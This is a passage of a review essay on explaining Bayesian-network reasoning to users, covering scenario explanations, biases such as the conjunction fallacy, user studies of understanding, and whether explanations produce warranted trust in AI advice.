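The best argument for scenarios is that people already think in stories. Pennington and Hastie's experiments showed that jurors make sense of evidence by forming stories. However, Henrion and Druzdzel acknowledge that psychologists have mostly studied how such stories distort judgments of probability. Henrion and Druzdzel hoped to keep the form people prefer and let the program choose the stories and calculate their probabilities.

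One source of distortion is a missing story. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein 2012, first published in 1978) examined how people use diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. One group of car mechanics saw seven branches of reasons why a car might not start, including "all other problems", and estimated how many of 100 cases belonged to each. Another group saw the diagram without three of the main branches. Their estimates for "all other problems" should have risen by the whole share of the missing branches, but rose by only part of it. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow 1994) tested three possible reasons: people may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure what "all other" covers, or may trust the diagram to be complete.

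QIQ avoids this error for the scenarios it groups together by calculating and printing their total. It can't do so for causes missing from the network. Suppose dust in the house, which is not in the sneeze network, has a 5 percent chance of making Harry sneeze. The chance that he has neither a cold nor an allergy would then be 0.23 instead of zero, and the probability of a cold would fall from 0.52 to 0.40. QIQ's explanation begins with the statement that the sneezing "must have been caused by cold or allergy". It would be more honest to add that the network contains no other causes.

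Detail can also make a story seem more probable than it is. *Conjunction Fallacy* recounts a 1982 experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional analysts to forecast events of the following year. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other judged the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the first event includes every case of the second. *Burdensome Details* suggests that people average the plausibility of the parts of a story, so a plausible detail can make up for an implausible claim. A correct calculation multiplies the probabilities, so adding a detail can never raise the result.

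Some critics say that people may misread such questions. Someone who sees "a suspension" next to "an invasion and a suspension" may take the first to mean a suspension without an invasion. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* answers that the effect also appears when separate groups judge each statement, as the analysts did. A better objection is that the mention of Poland reminded the second group of a way relations could break down that the first group had overlooked. In that case, the first group's estimate was too low, and the detail may have improved the second group's.

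This reply makes the analysts look more reasonable, but the problem remains for an explanation program, because people's estimates depend on which details they see, whichever reading is right. In the cat story, a sequence of events leads to Harry's sneezing, while the rival story consists mainly of a cold and things that didn't happen. If he finds the cat story more convincing for that reason, he can correct his impression only by looking at the printed probabilities, 0.48 and 0.47.

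### Rare stories with high stakes

Selecting scenarios by probability can hide the one that matters most. Suppose a patient's chest pain has a 0.70 probability of being a strained muscle, 0.27 of being acid reflux and 0.03 of being a heart attack. If the target is "not a strained muscle", the heart attack makes up exactly 10 percent of the target's probability, so QIQ would leave it under "other". Henrion and Druzdzel propose considering a scenario's consequences as well as its probability, so that an unlikely scenario that ends in death could rank above a likelier one that is harmless. If missing a heart attack is 100 times as bad as missing reflux, its expected loss is about 11 times as large, and the heart attack should come first.

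DIAVAL, Díez's expert system for heart disease, took a step in this direction. Its builders rated the medical importance of each variable, and the program displayed only diagnoses that exceeded one threshold for importance and another for probability. Lacave and Díez describe the thresholds as a way for users to control the level of detail. They remove trivial diagnoses, but they would still hide an unlikely heart attack, because a diagnosis has to exceed both. Multiplying the probability by the loss would avoid this.

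Somebody then has to decide how bad each outcome is, and the user may disagree. A frightening story may also seem more probable because the program presents it in detail. The program should therefore show the heart attack's probability of 0.03 and note that the heart attack is listed because of its consequences.

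## Do people understand the model better with an explanation?

Suppose Harry reads that the barking raised the probability of a cold by 18 points, because a dog could have made the paw marks. To find out whether he has understood, a researcher could ask him if the explanation was clear, or how much the barking raised the probability. The researcher could also ask him about a new case. Ann, who has the same allergy, starts to sneeze in another house. She finds no paw marks on the furniture, and then hears a dog bark. How does the barking change the probability that she has a cold?

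The sneeze network puts the probability of a cold at 0.67 both before and after Ann hears the dog, because there are no paw marks for a dog to explain. Harry could find the explanation clear and remember the 18 points, yet still think the barking is evidence that Ann has a cold.

Studies of explanations for Bayesian networks have mostly measured whether people feel they understand the model. This is different from whether people can report what an explanation states, which a few studies have measured, and from whether they can predict what the model will do in a new case, on which there is very little evidence.

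### Liking an explanation and learning from it

People don't always learn most from the explanations they like best. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* compared ways of explaining a self-driving car's decisions. People rated text as more usable, but they predicted the car's actions more accurately with decision trees, which are diagrams of tests that lead to an action. Their ratings also depended on things other than the explanation's content. People with computer science experience liked text less than others did, and people who had seen the car crash thought worse of the system that explained the car's decisions.

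An explanation may also raise people's ratings of their own understanding, whatever it contains. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), an AI system recommended how to cook an egg and explained itself in one of three formats. Adding any explanation made people more likely to agree that they understood the recommendations and that they understood how the system worked.

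### Forty questions about two networks

Nyberg and colleagues ran the best test of whether explanations help people understand Bayesian networks. They tested their own explanations, which show how much each finding contributes, given all the other findings. They recruited 124 people online in the UK and split them into four groups of 30 to 32. Everyone saw a standard display of a network, with bars for the probabilities. One group saw only this display, the second also got a verbal explanation, the third got a visual explanation with coloured and animated arrows, and the fourth got both explanations.

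To take part, people had to answer at least half the questions correctly in a tutorial about a car battery. Another 55 people failed it, dropped out or ran out of time. A second tutorial taught each group to use its own display. The main test had 40 multiple-choice questions about two networks, and participants earned 25p for every correct answer.

One of these networks, about the same size as Harry's, describes a fictitious skin condition called Dermascare. Visiting a certain beach or using a certain sunscreen can cause Dermascare, which can cause bruising and peeling. A genetic mutation can also cause peeling. People who visit the beach are more likely to use the sunscreen and to eat a local ice cream. The researchers made two versions of each network, with different probability tables and correct answers, so that participants could not do well by relying on common sense.

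| Type of question | Number | What participants had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 4 | A fact from the story |
| Control with inference | 9 | How one variable affects another, using only the story |
| Finding | 11 | How much a finding changes the target |
| Common effect | 7 | How much a finding would matter if a rival cause were unknown |
| Path | 6 | How strongly a finding acts through one route |
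| Path with inference | 3 | What a further finding would do, given what the explanation says about a route |

The explanations made no detectable difference on the control questions, which people could answer without them. All three kinds of explanation raised the average mark on the finding, common-effect and path questions, by 0.21 to 0.51 per question, where a correct answer earned 1.

Nyberg and colleagues also report odds ratios, which divide the odds of a correct answer with one display by the odds with another.

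| Comparison | Finding | Common effect | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both against neither | 13.5 | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| Verbal against neither | 10.1 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Visual against neither | 5.6 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Both against visual | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Both against verbal | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Verbal against visual | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

An odds ratio of 13.5 is very large. Someone with a 30 percent chance of answering a question correctly without an explanation would have about an 85 percent chance with the combined explanation.

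The evidence that combining text and visuals works better than using either alone is weaker. The combined explanation clearly beat the visual one on finding questions (p = 0.007, meaning a difference this large would be rare if the two were equally good). The paper also describes the combination as significantly better than text alone on path questions, but its table gives a p-value of 0.075, above the usual limit of 0.05.

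The visual group did about as well as the verbal group on path questions, even though every question was in words. It also had the lowest average score on a paper-folding test of spatial ability, 0.43 compared with 0.62 for the group without explanations. Colouring the arrows along a route therefore seems to show the route well, even to people who are not especially good at spatial tasks.

### Using a route instead of reporting it

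The explanations did not detectably help participants answer the three questions that required a further inference about a path. In one, participants already had four findings, including that someone had used the sunscreen. According to the explanation, this finding made a visit to the beach more likely, which greatly increased the probability of Dermascare. The question was what would happen if they also learned that the person had eaten the ice cream. They had to remember from the story that beach visitors buy the ice cream, infer that a visit was now more likely, and conclude that Dermascare was too.

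A similar question for Harry would be how the probability of a cold would change if he saw a cat after hearing the dog. An explanation of the barking includes the cat as a step in the reasoning from the barking to the cold, but Harry would have to work out for himself that seeing the cat lowers the probability.

The experiment had only three such questions and about 30 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Still, all three kinds of explanation helped significantly less on these questions than on the ordinary path questions. Nyberg and colleagues think their participants had too little training to do well. They may be right, since 58 of the 124 had no experience with Bayesian networks and another 37 rated their experience as low. But explanations are mostly meant for people without such training, and these participants had just completed two tutorials.

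The explanations may also have helped so much on the other questions because they contained the answers. One common-effect question asks how much the peeling would raise the probability of Dermascare if nobody knew about the mutation. The verbal explanation already states that the peeling "greatly increases" the probability in that situation, and "greatly increase" is one of the options, so participants could answer without predicting a new case. A question tests prediction only if the explanation doesn't already give the answer. If Harry's explanation had included a sentence about houses without paw marks, the question about Ann would only test whether he had read it.

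The group without explanations could not look up these answers. In ordinary software for Bayesian networks, they could have deleted the mutation from the findings and watched the bar for Dermascare move, or inspected the probability tables. The experiment ran on a survey platform and left out both functions. The large odds ratios therefore compare people who had the answer on the screen with people who had to guess or work it out from incomplete information.

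Letting people experiment with a network might be a strong alternative to explaining it. In *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (2020), lay people given a tool for building Bayesian networks and some training in it solved complex probability problems better than a control group with only general training in probability. The study doesn't show that they understood the reasoning, because the tool did the calculations. Still, an explanation should be compared with a network that the user can change, which Nyberg and colleagues' experiment did not do.

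The experiment shows that people with little experience can read these explanations correctly, including the statements about interactions between findings. The result may not extend to working software, because the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, from templates, for small networks of true-or-false variables. A program that generates explanations for a hospital's network would have to choose which of many routes and interactions to mention, and people might find its explanations much harder to follow.

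Participants with higher marks tended to rate their display as more usable, with a correlation of 0.41, although nobody had told them their marks. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, the group without explanations gave its display an average of 50, and the other groups gave theirs 58 to 60. Once the researchers took the marks into account, the kind of explanation had little or no direct effect on the ratings. Differences in marks account for only about 17 percent of the variation in ratings, so a developer who has only the ratings would know little about who understood the network.

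### Which explanations people find clear

Most other studies have asked people what they thought of an explanation. Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, showed 20 people from different professions a homicide case that Vlek and colleagues had modelled as a network. Eight of them had never heard of Bayesian networks. The participants saw the network and four explanations of it: Vlek and colleagues' scenarios, argument trees by Timmer and colleagues, a table based on an early version of Kyrimi's incremental method, and a text that described the most probable explanation. In interviews or an online form, they explained each one in their own words and then compared them.

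The network itself and the scenarios were voted the easiest to understand, with 11 votes. The network also got 11 votes for giving the most insight, compared with four for the scenarios and three for the text. Twelve people reached a conclusion from the scenarios without doubts. The table did worst, with 11 votes for most confusing, and 13 people could not reach any conclusion from it. Several people did not understand its "levels" of detail or the "average scenario" it used for comparison.

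Butz and colleagues acknowledge that the case may have favoured the scenario method, because the method's inventors had designed the case for it. But participants talked about scenarios 13 times, and not only when discussing that method, which supports Henrion and Druzdzel's observation that people compare whole stories.

The study measured whether people felt able to draw a conclusion, not whether the conclusion was right. This matters because the explanations differ in content as well as form. The most probable explanation can contradict the posterior, as when Harry has only sneezed. The argument trees can lead to an impossible conclusion, as when he has also heard the dog. Someone could understand either explanation perfectly and still form a false belief about the network.

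The votes for the network also need some caution, because seven comments asked what the arrows meant or how the researchers had produced the drawings, and nine asked about the percentages. Butz's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing medical decision making with Bayesian networks*, concludes from this line of studies that most people find the graph the easiest presentation but can misinterpret it, and advises against relying on it alone. This fits the sneeze network, whose graph is easy to read but doesn't show why a barking dog is evidence for a cold. The thesis also reports that people find short sentences or arguments easier than tables with additional probabilities.

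*Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022), by the same researchers, compares four methods more fully. Nyberg and colleagues say it measured people's performance as well as their opinions, but its own abstract describes a survey of "perceived understanding". Such a survey can help a designer remove confusing labels, but it cannot show which method gives people a more accurate picture of the network.

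Clinicians may judge these displays differently from the general public. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, clinicians assessed three ways of explaining predictions about which patients needed to go to hospital, including a Bayesian network and SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs. They generally rated SHAP as the most understandable, although ratings varied with expertise, specialty and where they worked. A list of inputs with a number for each is quick to read, but it leaves out interactions, such as the one between Harry's barking dog and the paw marks. Ratings of understandability also correlated strongly with ratings of how well clinicians could act on an explanation, so both may partly reflect a general impression.

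### A preference for the step-by-step route

Sevilla and colleagues asked people to rate factor arguments, which describe the routes from the findings to the target one step at a time. The study compared these arguments with Kyrimi and colleagues' incremental method, which lists the important findings for and against a result, and with a baseline that stated only how the target's probability had changed. All three came with pictures of the Bayesian network. The 25 participants worked in computer science or engineering and were professional contacts of the researchers, but did not know which method the researchers had invented. The researchers excluded four who had misunderstood the task or rushed through it.

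Each participant judged explanations of two cases from ASIA, the chest-disease network, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Factor arguments | Baseline | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to follow | 3.83 | 3.63 | 2.93 |
| Helped me understand how and why the probability changed | 4.10 | 3.24 | 3.15 |
| Votes for the most helpful | 27 | 9 | 5 |

The difference in ease between factor arguments and the baseline is not statistically significant. Sevilla and colleagues point out that the baseline was short and clarified nothing, so it is unsurprising that people could follow it. The second question is more informative, and factor arguments did clearly better on it than both alternatives. The 41 votes also favored factor arguments, but they came from 21 people, most of whom voted twice, so they are not independent. Everyone also saw the baseline first, so they already knew what had changed when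 they read why.

Some participants thought the factor arguments had too much detail, while others found the detail useful. The incremental method confused people who could not see why it ignored some of the evidence, or what it meant for a finding not to support the change. When participants were asked about combinations of methods, they most often chose factor arguments with the baseline, which got 19 of 36 votes. This combination is sensible because a user can see the overall change first and, if it is surprising, read how the evidence led to it.

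These ratings don't show whether the participants could have used the explanations to answer a question about lung cancer. The ratings also could not have revealed the method's errors, because an explanation can be clear even if it wrongly gives the barking no strength.

*Evaluating the Usefulness of Counterfactual Explanations from Bayesian Networks* (Butz, Hommersom and colleagues, 2024) studied which "if only" explanations people want. Participants chose between a direct cause and a more distant cause that they might be able to change. For example, they could read that they would not have heartburn if they had less stomach acid, or if they had eaten a banana. The 49 participants chose the explanation they considered easier to act on in 402 of 637 answers. They had no consistent preference about the length of the causal chain, choosing longer chains for a car accident and shorter ones for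 a loan. The study therefore gives no general support to BANTER's rule of showing the shorter of two equally strong chains.

The explanation that mentions the banana gives better advice, but the one that mentions stomach acid shows more of how the network connects food to heartburn. The participants never saw the networks, so their choices show which explanations they find useful, but not what they would have learned from them. A program that selects explanations by popularity could give good advice while leaving users unable to check its reasoning.

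### Tests that are still missing

Researchers also haven't kept track of the existing user studies. In 2024, Sevilla and colleagues knew of only one study dedicated to evaluating explanations of Bayesian networks with users, which Butz's group published in 2022. In 2025, Nyberg and colleagues counted that study and Sevilla and colleagues' as the only two quantitative user studies of verbal explanations. Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, also counted two, but theirs were Sevilla and colleagues' study and one in which Kyrimi and colleagues showed their method to 16 medical experts.

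All three counts leave out Elsaesser's experiment from the 1980s and Suermondt and Cooper's evaluation of INSITE from the 1990s. Leaving out Elsaesser's experiment is a serious omission because it scored people's answers, which several of the recent studies did not. If later researchers had known about it, they might have focused on whether people can solve a new problem once the explanation is gone, a question the experiment left open.

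Studies of other kinds of AI offer some designs to borrow. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) studied systems that make recommendations to groups. Participants had to choose the right recommendation in a new scenario and pick a change that would alter a given recommendation. The researchers asked separately whether people felt they understood the model. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) asked people ten questions about two applicants they had not seen before, and also kept clarity ratings separate from the test score.

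A similar test for Bayesian networks could show people several explained cases, then remove the explanations and ask them how the target would change in new cases. A simple rule should fail in some of the new cases. Someone who has learned only that barking favours a cold will be right about a second visitor who sneezes and sees paw marks, but wrong about Ann. A control group should be free to change the findings and watch the probabilities, so that the test shows what the explanation adds.

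Such a test matters even more when the explanation is a fluent text without a graph beside it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read AI models' reasoning towards an answer and tried to identify which parts causally depended on which others. On average, they answered 29 percent of the 50 multiple-choice questions correctly. People did no better if they had a scientific or technical background, were used to reading such texts, or took longer over the questions.

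## Do explanations lead people to trust the model when they should?

Suppose dogs set off Harry's allergy as readily as cats do. The sneeze network has no arrow from the dog to the allergy, so after the barking it still gives a cold a probability of 0.45. With the arrow added, the probability would be about 0.10, because the dog itself could have made him sneeze. An explanation that traces the route from the barking to the cold would let Harry spot the missing arrow, but one that gives only the 18-point change could make him more confident in a wrong answer.

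Developers of explanation programs have often aimed to increase trust. Kyrimi and colleagues, for example, start from the view that clinicians will not accept advice from a model they neither understand nor trust. Increasing trust is sensible when the model deserves it, but an explanation that makes people trust every output will also make them accept the model's mistakes.

### Warranted trust

Trust is warranted if people rely on a model when it is right and not when it is wrong. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the model worse would lower the trust. Distrust is warranted if the model's failings cause it. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads people to ignore a model that could help them.

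*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that people can have the right amount of trust for the wrong reason. For example, a physician who accepts every diagnosis a program gives will do well as long as the program is always right. But the physician would still accept its diagnoses if someone corrupted its probability tables, so the trust was not warranted even when the program was right.

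To test for warranted trust, a study therefore has to include wrong outputs and a comparison group that sees the same outputs without explanations. It also helps to ask people for their own answers first, because if someone already agreed with the advice, researchers can't tell whether they relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as giving up a correct answer for wrong advice, and its opposite as keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice.

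The meaning of "wrong" is less obvious for a Bayesian network, since a 0.45 probability that Harry has a cold is compatible with his having one or not. Experimenters usually count an output as wrong if the answer it favours is false. But a sound network that gives a diagnosis a probability of 0.7 should be wrong about it 30 percent of the time, and no explanation of its reasoning could show which cases those are. Explanations can help only with avoidable mistakes, such as a missing arrow, a bad table entry or a finding entered incorrectly.

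### The INSITE evaluation

Suermondt and Cooper tested INSITE, the program that measures a finding's influence by leaving it out, on six anaesthesia residents and seven fourth-year medical students. Each worked through ten operating-theatre cases, each with a short description of the patient and nine monitor readings. They wrote down the possible diagnoses and what they would do next, then consulted ALARM, the network for monitoring patients under anaesthesia, and answered the same questions again. In half the cases they saw only ALARM's probabilities, and in the other half they could also ask INSITE to explain them. This produced 130 assessments, 65 with explanations and 65 without.

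| Number of assessments in which | ALARM alone | ALARM with INSITE |
|---|---|---|
| The person added a new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| Wrong diagnoses became a larger share of the list | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong diagnoses became a smaller share of the list | 13 | 16 |
| Confidence seemed to rise | 19 | 31 |
| Confidence seemed to fall | 10 | 4 |
| The person rated ALARM's model as too simple | 14 | 24 |
| The person rated the presentation as better than "clear" | 0 | 8 |

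An anaesthesiologist who had worked on neither program judged which diagnoses were correct and estimated confidence from the actions people planned. A simpler measure of confidence, which sorted the actions into four categories, showed no significant difference. People also did not rate the advice as more helpful when it came with explanations.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Suermondt and Cooper report p = 0.03 for the new wrong diagnoses and p = 0.01 for the increase in the share of wrong ones. Both values seem to come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in INSITE's favour. Two-sided tests give about 0.06 and 0.03. The tests also treat the 130 assessments as independent, although each person supplied ten of them.

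A larger problem is that ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first in all ten cases. Suermondt and Cooper chose such cases so that the computer wouldn't mislead anyone, but this meant that any improvement in people's diagnoses also brought them closer to ALARM's. A program that only persuaded people to accept ALARM's conclusions would have produced the same results. Suermondt and Cooper recognise this, and leave open whether INSITE would help users reject bad advice or give them "false confidence in incorrect conclusions".

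The only hint of an answer comes from people's ratings of ALARM's model. They judged the same model too simple more often when they could see its reasoning. Suermondt and Cooper think the explanations showed people how many possibilities the network left out. If they are right, the explanations had begun to give people a good reason to distrust the model. But the difference has a p-value of 0.10, so it could easily be due to chance, and confidence also rose.

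### Later studies with clinicians and the public

Kyrimi and colleagues used much the same design to test their network that predicts coagulopathy, the failure of the blood to clot. Sixteen clinicians assessed ten injured patients, first on their own and then with the network's prediction. For half the patients, they also got an explanation that listed the intermediate variables involved and the findings for and against the prediction.

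The explanations had no detectable effect on how much the clinicians said they trusted the predictions (p = 0.82). They also had no detectable effect on how useful the clinicians found the predictions for confirming or revising an assessment, and nobody's planned actions changed. For patients who did develop coagulopathy, the clinicians thought it more likely when they had an explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.048). For the other patients, the explanations did not lower the clinicians' estimates. One result just below 0.05 among this many tests is weak evidence of a benefit.

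A panel had again selected only cases the network got right. The clinicians were very experienced, and the predictions almost always matched what they expected, so they had little reason to change their trust in the network. One called the prediction "reassuring when agrees with my prediction", which suggests trust based on agreement rather than on the network's reasoning. Another asked whether a lactate level of 4.5 counted against coagulopathy while 4.6 would count for it. This clinician had used the explanation to question how the model treats a measurement, but the study included no cases where such a doubt would have exposed an error.

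Explanations seemed to raise trust among the general public. Babakov and colleagues recruited 124 people online, taught them the basics of Bayesian networks and gave them a five-question quiz.

| Quiz question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| What is the study for? | 95.9% |
| What does a Bayesian network model? | 98.3% |
| Which of these is an example of a variable? | 65.3% |
| Which causal statement matches the arrows? | 84.3% |
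| Can an abnormal X-ray change the probability of its causes? | 85.1% |

The last result is encouraging, because many people might expect evidence to travel only in the direction of the arrows. But the introduction had told participants that it doesn't, so the question tested whether they had understood this. The researchers chose test cases that involved explaining away, but left it out of the introduction because they thought it too difficult for the public.

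The researchers analysed 88 responses after excluding people who rushed, gave unusable answers or got fewer than four questions right. Each person saw one prediction about a car accident. In one case, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical costs were about $10,000. The network raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8 to 55.3 percent. Participants rated their prediction, then read an explanation made of factor arguments and rated the explanation. Most agreed that the explanation increased their trust, many strongly.

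The study by Babakov and colleagues shows that people like being given reasons, but not that their trust was warranted. The researchers asked about trust only after the explanation, and they asked whether the explanation had increased it, a wording that invites agreement. No comparison group read a different or meaningless explanation, and neither case contained a mistake for participants to find. The researchers also excluded everyone with a low quiz score, and these were the people most likely to be misled.

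The written comments are more informative than the ratings. Some participants wanted to know where the network's initial probabilities came from. Others noticed that the text and the picture didn't match. The text might use "weakly raises" for one route's effect on the probability of severe damage, while the picture showed the large total change. So at least some members of the public read explanations critically enough to catch an inconsistency. A study that included a few faulty networks could have measured how often people catch one.

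### When the advice is sometimes wrong

Researchers who study other kinds of AI have run many experiments with faulty advice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026; XAI means explainable AI) combined 33 studies of classification tasks. People who got AI advice with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people who got no help, but only 0.09 better than people who got the advice alone. With a gain of 0.09, the average person who gets explanations would outscore about 54 percent of those who get only the advice.

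Even this may be an overestimate. The gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with the highest. The kind of explanation made no significant difference. The gain was 0.11 for lists of how much each input contributed, which resemble the contributions of findings in a Bayesian network, 0.07 for similar past examples and −0.02 for "what if" explanations.

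Haag's measure is the share of correct decisions, which can rise even if people get no better at spotting mistakes. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of yes-or-no cases, and people accept a share *R* of its right answers and a share *W* of its wrong ones. Then

accuracy = *a* × *R* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *W*).

An explanation that makes people 5 points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, changes their accuracy by 5 × (2*a* − 1) points, where *a* is the share of the AI's answers that are right. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, accuracy rises by 4 points, even though people have only become more compliant. If it is right half the time, accuracy doesn't change. In the INSITE and coagulopathy studies, where the AI was always right, any extra compliance would have looked like better judgment.

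Researchers therefore have to report *R* and *W* separately to find out whether trust is warranted. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports both for an experiment in which 240 people judged the prices of used cars. The AI based its advice on photographs and technical specifications, and was right 75 percent of the time. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong advice more often, so they did not make errors easier to catch. People's accuracy still rose, as one would expect when most of the advice is right.

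Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the AI's advice more often, whether or not it was right. When the conclusions disagreed, seeing them made no difference. The AI was equally accurate in both situations in this experiment, so people should have ignored the agreement as they rightly ignored the disagreement. Users of programs such as INSITE, which list the findings for and against a conclusion, may likewise take a one-sided list as proof and pay little attention to a mixed one.

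Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, offer a reason why explanations can have so little effect on errors. They gave 200 people AI advice on a price classification task, with or without a display of how much each feature had contributed to the advice. People who found the AI more transparent were less likely to give up a correct answer for wrong advice. But they also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the decision, and both attitudes were associated with accepting more wrong advice. Because only the explanations were assigned at random, it is less certain that the attitudes caused the behaviour.

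### Judging answers one cannot check

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the position of an overseer, who must judge an AI model's outputs or plans. The researchers showed school leavers answers from the language model DeepSeek R1 to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose the answers so that half were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an argument but mostly not enough to solve the problems. Each of five groups saw something different, and participants earned money for every correct judgment.

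| What people saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

People who saw an argument for the answer accepted more right answers but also slightly more wrong ones. Those who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. People who saw the full reasoning text told right answers from wrong ones just as well, and the summary also led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did. Palod and colleagues' own figures therefore don't support their claim that only the arguments on both sides improved people's ability to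 tell right answers from wrong ones.

The two best versions were the full text and the two-sided arguments. People who saw the two-sided arguments rejected more of both the right and the wrong answers, by about 7 percentage points each. The two-sided arguments are therefore the better choice when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, as it usually is in medicine or in overseeing a powerful AI system. With only 25 people in each group, however, these differences could easily be chance.

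Participants rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding the AI 83 percent of the time, more than any other version, although it led them to accept the most wrong answers. They rated the full reasoning text helpful least often, at 56.5 percent. When they found that text helpful, they accepted the answer 87 percent of the time, and 56 percent of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, those figures were 36 percent and 67 percent.

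### Explanations that people can check

Explanations have helped people catch errors in some experiments. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten verbal logic questions from the US law school admission test, with AI advice that was wrong on four of them. People who saw only the AI's answer followed 62.5 percent of the right advice and corrected 27.5 percent of the errors. Those who also saw an explanation written by a language model followed 89.2 percent and corrected 47.5 percent. They answered 72.5 percent of the questions correctly and were the only group to beat the AI's own 60 percent. But they still missed more than half of the AI's errors, and each group had only 20 people. The paper also prints the same test statistic for error correction and for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a mistake.

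The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people had to infer the missing panel of a pattern. Those who read a language model's explanation corrected only 16.2 percent of the model's errors. In a separate experiment with 27 people, accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when participants saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same when they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

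A likely reason for the contrast is that people could check explanations of verbal arguments more easily than explanations of visual patterns. Someone can compare each step of a verbal argument with the text of the question. An explanation of a visual pattern has to be translated back into shapes, which may be as hard as solving the puzzle. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research that fits this account, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only if they make checking the advice easier, or more worthwhile, than simply trusting it. Suermondt and Cooper similarly worried that busy clinicians might not ask for INSITE's explanations at all if doing so took extra time.

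Sources seem to work for the same reason. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources that people could verify reduced their reliance on wrong ones, according to *PaperTrail* (2026). Visible inconsistencies in an explanation also made people less likely to accept a wrong answer.

Showing how certain the AI is can also help. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying the AI's confidence significantly improved how well people's reliance on it matched its accuracy, while written explanations made little difference. But in Cohen and colleagues' logic study, people who saw the probability of each possible answer did no better overall than those who saw only the AI's choice. A Bayesian network already reports its confidence as the posterior, and this doesn't protect against errors in the network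 itself. For example, Harry's 0.45 is equally precise whether or not the arrow is missing.

Other designs use cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by having them commit to an answer first. This reduces over-reliance, but *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports that it doesn't make reliance more appropriate overall, because people reject good advice as well as bad. The INSITE and coagulopathy studies both asked clinicians for their own assessment before showing them the network's prediction. This may have made the clinicians more careful than they would be on a ward, where they could read the prediction first.

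For Bayesian networks, these results favour explanations that users can check against something outside the model. Harry, for example, can compare the route from the barking to the cold with what he knows about his allergies. A balance sheet would not help him, even with findings on both sides, because all its weights come from the same faulty tables. The explanation has to include the network's assumption that cats are the only cause of his allergy.

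An experiment could test this directly by removing arrows from the network or altering table entries in half the cases. Some physicians would see only the posterior, some a list of contributions and some the route, and the researchers would count how many right and wrong conclusions each group accepted. Some altered entries should contradict what physicians know, and others should be errors they cannot recognise. If the route helps only when the entries contradict what physicians know, its benefit depends on the user's existing knowledge.

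## How far may an explanation depart from the computation?

Harry can spot the missing arrow between the dog and his allergy only if the explanation he reads describes the network that produced the 0.45. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the computation or belief it describes. A program could achieve perfect fidelity by printing every multiplication, but nobody would read the result. Real explanations leave out steps, use approximate values, or justify a conclusion with reasoning the program never used.

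### Too much to print

The number of scenarios doubles with each true-or-false variable. The sneeze network has 128 scenarios, and a network with 37 such variables, as many as ALARM has, would have about 137 billion. The number of routes also grows quickly: in a network of ten variables with an arrow between every pair, 109,601 routes join any two variables. Real networks have far fewer arrows, but Sevilla warns that the number of routes can still grow factorially with the number of variables, and that the number of arguments one can build from those routes grows exponentially on top of that.

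Programs limit the work by searching only part of the network. To explain a result from 19 findings in ALARM, Sevilla considered only routes up to length seven and combined at most three at a time. Limits like these left too many arguments whose strengths depended on one another, so Sevilla added a second pass that checks the arguments in pairs and merges those that interact.

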